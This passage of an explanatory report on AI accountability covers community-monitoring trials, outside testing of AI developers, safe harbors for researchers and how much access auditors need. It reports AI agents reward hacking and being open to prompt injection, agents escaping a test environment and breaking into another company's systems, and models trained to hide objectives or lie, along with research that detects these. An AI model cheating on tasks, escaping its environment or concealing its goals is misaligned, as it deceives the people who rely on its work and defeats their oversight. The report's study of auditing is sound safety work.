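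Invitations clearly reduced the theft of wages, though the averages don't show this. In villages with invitations, the share of wages that went missing fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. Officials typically stole wages by persuading people to work for free and then billing the project for their labour. A worker who discovered this could demand the money for himself. If he exposed the theft of gravel, the whole village would share the benefit, but he alone would make an enemy. Theft of materials, which made up most of the cost of a road, did not fall.

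Olken doubts that workers knew more about wages than about gravel, because villagers' suspicions matched the overpricing of materials but bore almost no relation to missing wages. The effect on wages was also smaller where more of the workers came from outside the village and so could not attend the meetings. He calls this evidence speculative, but it suggests that lack of a reason to act was a bigger obstacle than lack of information.

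Village leaders could also take over the process. When schools handed out the comment forms, missing spending fell by between five and nine percentage points, although some of these estimates are not statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall and the comments were more favourable, apparently because the heads had given the forms to people likely to praise the project.

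### Report cards for clinics

Olken suggested that community monitoring might work better for services such as medical care, where each patient has a personal stake. A trial of 50 rural clinics in Uganda, reported in Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009), seemed to support this. In half of the clinics' areas, local organisations gave residents and staff a report card on the clinic's performance and helped them meet and agree on a plan that residents would monitor. A year later, deaths among children under five were about a third lower in these areas than in the others, and outpatient visits were 20 per cent higher.

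Of these studies, a follow-up came closest to testing whether disclosure and participation work only in combination. In *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) found that the gains had lasted. They also organised similar meetings around other clinics without giving anyone a report card, and these had no effect on care or health. Residents without data tended to complain about matters the clinic could not control, such as a lack of government funding, while those with data focused on what the staff could change.

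*The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), by Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson, describes a much larger trial that closely followed the design of the 2009 study. It covered 376 Ugandan health centres and more than 14,000 households. Patients received slightly better treatment and were somewhat more satisfied, but they did not use the centres more, and child mortality did not fall. The researchers also found no evidence that residents had begun to monitor the staff, so the modest improvement in treatment probably had another cause.

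Several things could explain why the first result did not recur. Child deaths are rare enough that a few more or fewer can change the result of a trial with 25 clinics on each side. Child mortality in Uganda had also fallen a long way in the decade between the two trials, which left less for any programme to improve. The original programme may also have had more committed organisers. These explanations are hard to separate, but the larger trial is the better guide for a policymaker considering report cards in a new place.

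The Transparency for Development project tested whether residents would do better with a plan of their own than with a more rigid programme. It ran in Indonesia and Tanzania, with 100 communities in the programme and 100 outside it in each country. Archon Fung, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, was on the research team. Residents received information about the care of mothers and newborns in their area and designed their own response. *Can Transparency and Accountability Programs Improve Health?* (Arkedis, Creighton, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) found no significant effect on the use or content of that care in either country. Most communities met regularly and attempted at least some of their plans, but only a minority achieved a tangible improvement. The action cycle failed at a late stage, after residents had understood the information and acted on it.

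### When openness reduces corruption

Trials like these take place within one or two countries, so they cannot show whether the wider political system matters. *Transparency Is Not Enough* (Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin, 2010) compared countries and found that available information does little to reduce corruption where education is poor, few people read newspapers or elections are not free and fair.

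They also distinguished between information an institution releases about itself and information others uncover, for example through a free press, and found the first kind less effective. This counts against relying on companies' own transparency reports, although the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Countries with a free press and educated voters differ from others in many ways, some of which may themselves reduce corruption.

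### What carries over to AI

Olken could check a village's accounts by digging up the road, but many of a developer's claims, such as what it paid its data workers, can't be checked by examining the finished model. An auditor of a developer would depend much more on internal records and interviews, and might, like the Indonesian auditors, find a lot of missing paperwork but little proof of serious wrongdoing.

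The villagers also had advantages that most people affected by AI lack. They used the road, knew the officials, elected the village head and could hold up the next payment. People affected by a foundation model are scattered across many countries. A job applicant may not know that an employer used a model to reject her, and she has no vote at the company that built it. If well-organised residents in Tanzania struggled to improve their local clinic, a public consultation on a model's safety is unlikely to achieve much unless the developer has to act on the results.

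Some groups can check more easily. Data workers know what they earned, as the road workers did, and authors can recognise their own books in a list of training data. Olken's results suggest that participation will work best on questions like these, where people can recover something for themselves. His reasoning favours professional auditors for harms spread thinly over millions of people, such as slightly worse medical advice.

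The certainty of an audit could deter misconduct by AI developers too. The Indonesian programme financed projects in about 15,000 villages a year, far too many to audit cheaply, whereas the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index covered 13 companies. A government could afford to audit every major developer, even if each audit cost thousands of times as much as a village audit on Java. But Olken's auditors worked for the state and the villages did not choose them, unlike the auditors that factories hired in a later trial in Gujarat, India. Olken also warned that his trial was short, and that villages might learn to bribe auditors they met year after year.

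Developers could also respond as the village officials and heart hospitals did, by changing their behavior in areas the checks don't cover. A company that expects an audit of its tests for biological weapons risks might move staff to those tests from other safety work, or choose tests that its model is likely to pass. This is easier when the auditor always follows the same published checklist.

Finally, the restaurant study could be corrected because California doctors and laboratories had reported salmonella cases for decades, independently of any research on restaurants. Nobody has kept a comparably long and complete record of harm from AI models. Even with the disease records, researchers took nearly 15 years to re-examine the finding on hospital admissions, and by then cities around the world had copied the policy.

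## What do outside experts find that developers do not report?

Outside experts on AI work much like Ho and his colleagues, who re-examined the research on restaurant grades without being commissioned to do so. They repeat a developer's tests to see whether the results hold, look for harms that its reports leave out, compare companies on the same test, and report the flaws they find.

Outside experts can do some of this work without any disclosure from the developer. For example, anyone with an account can ask a chatbot a thousand medical questions and grade the answers. Other work depends on what the developer publishes.

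### Repeating a developer's test

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 68 per cent on a medical exam. To repeat the test, a researcher needs the prompts (the exact text the model received), the code that ran and marked the exam, and the version of the model tested. Wan and colleagues point out that seemingly minor choices in a test's setup can greatly affect the result. Developers also update the models they sell without renaming them. If a researcher gets a different score, the first score may have been wrong or the model may have changed.

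A score that others can reproduce may still mislead if the exam questions were in the training data. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions were, and the model had memorised all 200 answers. If it also answered 480 of the other 800 correctly, it would score 68 per cent overall. Its 60 per cent score on those 800 is a better guide to how it would handle a new question, but an outsider can't calculate it without knowing which questions were in the training data.

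Most companies in the 2025 Index published scores without the means to check them:

| Information about the flagship model | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 (IBM) |
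| Code and prompts for repeating tests of safeguards | 0 |

Every company published a log of changes to its model, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, published no protocol for numbering versions and retiring old ones. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between the first and fourth rows to incentives. High capability scores help sell a model, while risk results may help someone sue over it.

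Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Repeating a published test cannot solve this, because the researcher learns only about the tests the company chose to publish.

### Harms that developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Each source scored 0 on a subject if it reported nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little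 explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.

Developers averaged 0.77 for how much detail they reported, and outsiders averaged 2.64. The method probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so a study that ignored the subject would seldom have been included, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. The scores also don't measure how good the tests were.

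Outsiders cover bias, unequal performance and sensitive content thoroughly, because they can test for these by using the model. Only 8 per cent of the developers' reports mentioned labour, and outsiders published almost nothing about it, since they would need facts they can't get by using the model, such as how many people labelled data and in which countries. Environmental impact is hard to estimate for a similar reason. One person at a developer told the researchers that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code.

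Developers used to publish more about their models' environmental impact. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on this subject, compared with 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit groups that develop models. One said that companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the decline in reporting on environmental impact, which developers know how to measure.

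A high score on the Index doesn't reliably indicate this kind of reporting. AI21 Labs came third in 2025 with 66 points, yet it averaged only 0.29 out of 3 across the seven subjects, tying with Z.ai for the lowest average among the 16 developers sampled. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Index covers one flagship model and the average covers several.

Outside experts also miss problems. They mostly study popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, so a model that few researchers have heard of may go unexamined even if a hospital or government relies on it.

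### Naming companies in public

The best-known evidence that uncommissioned tests can change a product predates today's chatbots. In their 2018 paper *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men but more than 20 per cent of darker-skinned women.

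The paper named all three companies. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two more companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
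| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Outsiders measured the improvement, so the evidence for it does not depend on the companies' claims.

It is harder to say whether publicity caused the improvement. There are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, which rules out the kind of before-and-after comparison that Jin and Leslie made between Los Angeles and the rest of California. Amazon's software might have been improving too, from an even worse start. The named companies knew what the test involved and could have focused on similar photographs, so their programs may have improved less on other faces. Still, the errors fell so far and so soon after publication that publicity is a plausible cause.

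This is evidence about V(G), the first section's term for the benefit of what outsiders achieve without disclosure. Buolamwini and her co-authors needed only access to the products and a good set of photographs.

### Comparing AI agents

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a much broader comparison in December 2026. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of them tests agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. It measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent. The figures were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8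 Flash.

Even the lowest rate matters if an agent is busy. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that agents meet such opportunities many times a day and that the target should be close to zero. If an agent cheats 0.8 per cent of the time and meets 100 independent opportunities, the chance that it cheats at least once is

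1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent.

This assumes that ordinary work resembles the test scenarios. The averages also don't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, as would a model that cheated 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. A customer could avoid the first model's cheating much more easily than the second's.

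Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted this best, with attacks succeeding 2.3 per cent of the time, although another Google model had one of the worst records for cheating. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a success rate of 64.7 per cent for attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

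Different tests of the same hazard can give very different figures. On CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the chance of cheating was 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both organisations found far less cheating by Opus 5.5 than by Grok, but a company that wanted to know how often its own agent would cheat could not simply rely on either organisation's figure.

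Outside testers should give readers the same details they demand from developers. However, publishing everything has a drawback, because developers could train their models on the test scenarios.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, whose model still came last on prompt injection. As a security company, it may also gain business when models look unsafe. The tracker is too new to show whether low scores change what developers do, but later results can be compared with a baseline for every company, which *Actionable Auditing* lacked.

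### Terms of service, bans and costs

To find out whether a model will help with a crime or produce hate speech, a researcher has to ask it to, and developers' terms of service usually forbid this. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that, as of March 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The companies could close a researcher's account or take legal action.

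The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. After an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

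Outside researchers also risk an expensive lawsuit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted material. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy does not stop companies from suing them.

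Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose less sensitive topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run without an account that Meta could close. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did such research, and nobody knows how many others were put off entirely.

### Safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises to people who test released models in good faith. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, the company would

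- not threaten or sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws;
- treat their work as authorised under computer-crime law, and make no claim over bypassed technical locks;
- waive any terms of service that would forbid the research;
- make it known that they acted in good faith if somebody else sues them.

In return, researchers would test only the agreed systems, avoid harming users, stop if they came across private data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

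Under the second promise, a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests.

Criminals could claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well, because anyone who broke the rules would lose protection, whoever they claimed to be. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company that sees many dangerous requests has to decide quickly whether to block them. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers and answer for any misuse. Companies could abuse this too, by recognising only a few friendly institutions.

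In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so a researcher whose results embarrassed either company had to rely on that company's goodwill. A company can also waive only its own claims. A tester who generates illegal images may still commit a crime, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to offer protection as well. Brundage and colleagues also call on policymakers to act, but they would protect only testers who follow established good practice, so that careless ones remain liable for harm.

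### Reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues including software security experts and lawyers, proposes a way for researchers to report the flaws they find. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow common rules. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws under a legal safe harbor, and a shared system would pass each report to everyone affected.

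Software security offers a model for reporting AI flaws. Researchers in that field routinely warn a company privately and publish later, which gives the company a deadline for fixing the problem. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, cites evidence that disclosure by outsiders has improved software security and greatly sped up companies' repairs.

This routine works less well for AI flaws. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on several rivals' models and on every product built on them. If one company fixes the flaw and publishes the details, it exposes the others. Security specialists have procedures for coordinating many companies, but *FLARE-AI* notes that the system has few precedents for flaws specific to machine learning. It may also be unclear when a developer has fixed a flaw, because retraining a model may only make the bad answer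 less frequent, whereas a programmer can often remove a faulty line of code.

### Credits and a right to data

Running thousands of prompts through a commercial model costs money, so some developers give researchers free credits. These credits may also make researchers dependent on the company they are studying. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Applicants without such contacts might never hear back.

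European law gives researchers stronger rights to data from social media companies and search engines. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who study risks to society can apply to a national regulator for internal data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company, which has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

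The article separately covers data that anyone can already see, such as public posts. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One of the three breaches was that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data by automated means.

X had used its terms of service much as AI developers use theirs, but the law overrode X's terms. Training a foundation model does not by itself place an equivalent duty on an AI developer under Article 40. A researcher might obtain data on how posts by xAI's chatbot Grok spread on X, but could not use the article to demand Grok's training data.

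### What developers have adopted

OpenAI was the first developer to act on safe harbor. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. The 2025 Index's seven indicators on monitoring after release include a policy on legal action against good-faith testers, a process for reporting flaws and a bug bounty (a reward for finding flaws).

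| Developer | Discloses how it grants researchers credits | Monitoring indicators met, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 7 |
| Writer | Yes | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | No | 5 |
| OpenAI | No | 5 |
| Amazon | No | 4 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 4 |
| Google | Yes | 3 |
| Mistral | No | 3 |
| Meta | Yes | 2 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | No | 0 |

The four developers in the last row had disclosed no policy on suing testers, no process for reporting flaws and no bug bounty that met the Index's criteria. Researchers can download models from Alibaba and DeepSeek and test them on their own computers, but they could not do this with the flagship models of Midjourney and xAI. A later xAI model, Grok 4.7, cheated in about half of Gray Swan's tests.

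The Index rewards only disclosure, so a point for safe harbor does not guarantee protection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbors among the steps developers and governments needed to take.

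## How much access does an independent auditor need?

Safe harbors protect people who test what any customer can use. An independent auditor can ask for more, such as a model's internal workings or the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. The earlier example of 1,000 models was based on the assumption that an independent auditor would pass one unsound model in five. A real auditor's error rate depends partly on what the developer lets it see.

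### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can only give a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, and grey-box access covers part of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, or information about how the developer built, tested and released the model.

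| What the auditor sees | Example of a claim it can check |
|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer published a safety policy before release |
| Inputs and outputs | The model treats men and women alike |
| Output probabilities | The same claim, with fewer queries |
| Activations | The reported answer really came from this question |
| Weights | Safety training removed a dangerous ability and did not just hide it |
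| Training data | The developer did not train on pirated books |
| Internal records and staff | The company followed its own release procedure |

An auditor with access only to public documents can check whether a developer published what it promised and whether its statements are consistent, but not whether those statements are true.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit should include at least black-box access. An auditor can then put new questions to the system instead of relying on past records, repeat them easily, and use the same test on models with different designs. The answers also show how the system would behave in practice, provided that the auditor is testing the model customers use and the developer passes on its real answers.

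A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing a word. If a model answers "yes", its output probabilities show whether "yes" had a 51 per cent or a 99 per cent chance.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a question into an answer. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it does or doesn't. If nobody could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers.

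With access to the weights, an auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. If fine-tuning brings back a dangerous ability, the developer's training had only hidden it, and someone who stole the weights, or a customer allowed to fine-tune the model, could recover it too.

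An auditor with access to the training data can settle questions that experiments on the model can't, such as whether the data includes a novelist's book or the exam questions used to test the model. Researchers who inspected widely used datasets found hateful and sexual content, including material related to child abuse, that earlier users had overlooked.

Internal records and interviews show how the company makes decisions. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model shortly before release miss much of this. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every deployment. Apollo gives the example of the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into the systems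 of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened much earlier in development than any final test. Models may also behave differently during tests, so auditors need records from development and ordinary use to compare with their own results.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose a certain phrase makes a model misbehave, and one prompt in a million contains it. An auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

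White-box access makes the search for failures less random. The auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use the result to choose the next change. Researchers used these calculations on open models to develop several attacks that turned out to be among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed.

Black-box tests also don't show which part of a product produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer, and so can't predict what would happen if the filter failed. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

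A finite set of queries can therefore prove that a model has a fault, but not that it has none. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit may do harm by giving the public or regulators false confidence, much like the captive audit in the earlier example.

The paper surveys techniques and doesn't compare complete audits done with different levels of access. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access. The authors acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect.

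Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, but it is a reasonable position for some claims.

### How many queries a fairness claim needs

Suppose a developer says that its model recommends men and women for interview at the same rate. An auditor sends the model n CVs from each group and compares the two rates, p₁ and p₂. Using the formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by Miller (2024), the 95 per cent margin of error for the gap is

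1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

If both rates are near one half, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25. To measure the gap to within 5 percentage points, the auditor needs

n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 768,

or about 770 queries per group. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many, about 3,070 per group.

The auditor could get the same precision with fewer CVs by sending each one twice and changing only the name. If the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about 384 pairs would be enough.

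Access to output probabilities also helps the auditor. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of giving the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Reading that chance directly, instead of marking a single answer, cuts the variance of the estimated score by two-thirds. If the chance of an interview varied in the same way, the auditor would need only about 256 CVs per group. This method doesn't work if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

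All these figures assume that the CVs are independent of one another. If many are near copies, the true margin of error is wider. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on a reading test.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

In theory, therefore, an auditor with more access can use fewer queries. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the limits of this trade-off.

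The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to carry out an audit. They varied how far into the model the probe's access reached, how many queries it could use, and its size, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

| Audit task | Effect of more queries | Effect of more access | Effect of a larger probe |
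|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting falsified answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 by about 0.19 in all | Little effect |
| Detecting lies | AUROC rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

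For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes. The fairness gap was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, so an error of 0.10 means ten percentage points. The probe received between four and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries helped most when the probe was large enough to use them. Access to activations added little, as one would expect, because the gap is calculated from the outputs alone.

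The second task simulated a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's genuine response to a different input. The researchers made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether the probe could separate honest responses from substituted ones.

They measured the probe's performance by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The probe gives each response a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen falsified response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three falsified responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The falsified response scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs,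 so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

With predicted labels alone, the probe scored about 0.50 no matter how many queries it had, because a yes or no contains no sign of which input produced it. The model's raw score added 0.08, and the layer of activations nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose.

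For the third task, the researchers used existing transcripts from four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

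Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer given to the probe, the one nearest the output. A probe with that layer and only 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. The results varied by model, though. Probes given only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, adding deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra transcripts could make up for the missing activations.

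Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Such a detector might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, it would raise 900 correct alarms and nearly 50,000 false ones over a million replies.

The probes also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. In another, the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and probes for two of the language models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent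 when a model lies for another reason.

These results are a weak basis for setting exact access rules. The small classifiers had only five input features and were trained on artificial data. The lies came from a benchmark, not from ordinary conversations. A better probe might do more with the same resources. Some reported scores are the best of 64 runs, so they overstate typical performance. Goyal and colleagues also tested access only up to activations, so they didn't measure the value of weights, training data or internal records.

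### Searching for an unknown fault

The probes in this experiment were trained on labelled examples of the fault they were meant to detect, but auditors often don't know what might be wrong with a model. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this harder situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find it.

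*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded in an auditing game. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to samples of the training data. Goyal and colleagues write that the team that failed could only query the model. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed. Only one team failed, so skill or luck may also have played a part.

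Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with AI agents in place of human auditors. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses.

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with its best tool. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many fragments of text, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. This counts as black-box access because the agent saw only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat window doesn't let users bypass the chat format.

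White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the easiest kind of model, but tended to lower it on the hardest kind. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but its output then often included false confessions, which led the agent to investigate faults the model didn't have. In other cases the agent failed to recognise what the evidence meant. For example, a tool found signs that one model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

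These results are evidence against the idea that deeper access automatically makes an audit better. They don't refute Casper and colleagues, because a human specialist or a stronger agent might use the same tools well. The planted behaviours were also narrow, and faults that emerge during ordinary training may be harder to find. An auditor who asks for white-box access should be able to say which tool it will use and how well that tool has worked on models with known faults.

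### Levels of access and assurance

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Broad topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
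| AL2 | Also output probabilities and fine-tuning | Also the methods of internal tests and the settings used in the released product | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Also full activations and direct access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

Even AL1 gives an auditor much more access than a paying customer gets. The auditor can test a version without safety training to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and can switch off the filters that would otherwise stop a chatbot from discussing bombs.

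Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which under the code means 20 working days for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. With so little time, evaluators can look for obvious faults but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

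They think developers could already offer AL2, but outside evaluators had not yet tried full white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A hidden trigger may be easy to find with white-box tools and very hard to find without them, even for an auditor who has all the training data. Goyal and colleagues found more room to substitute one kind of access for another, but they studied easier problems.

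Access levels describe only what the auditor saw, so a reader can't judge from them how far to trust the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What a reader may believe | What remains possible | Length | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors found no glaring problem in one system | The company's statements are wrong, or another system is unsafe | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
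| AAL-2 | In the areas sampled, practice matches policy | Problems in other areas, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | The conclusion is highly likely to be true of the whole company | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
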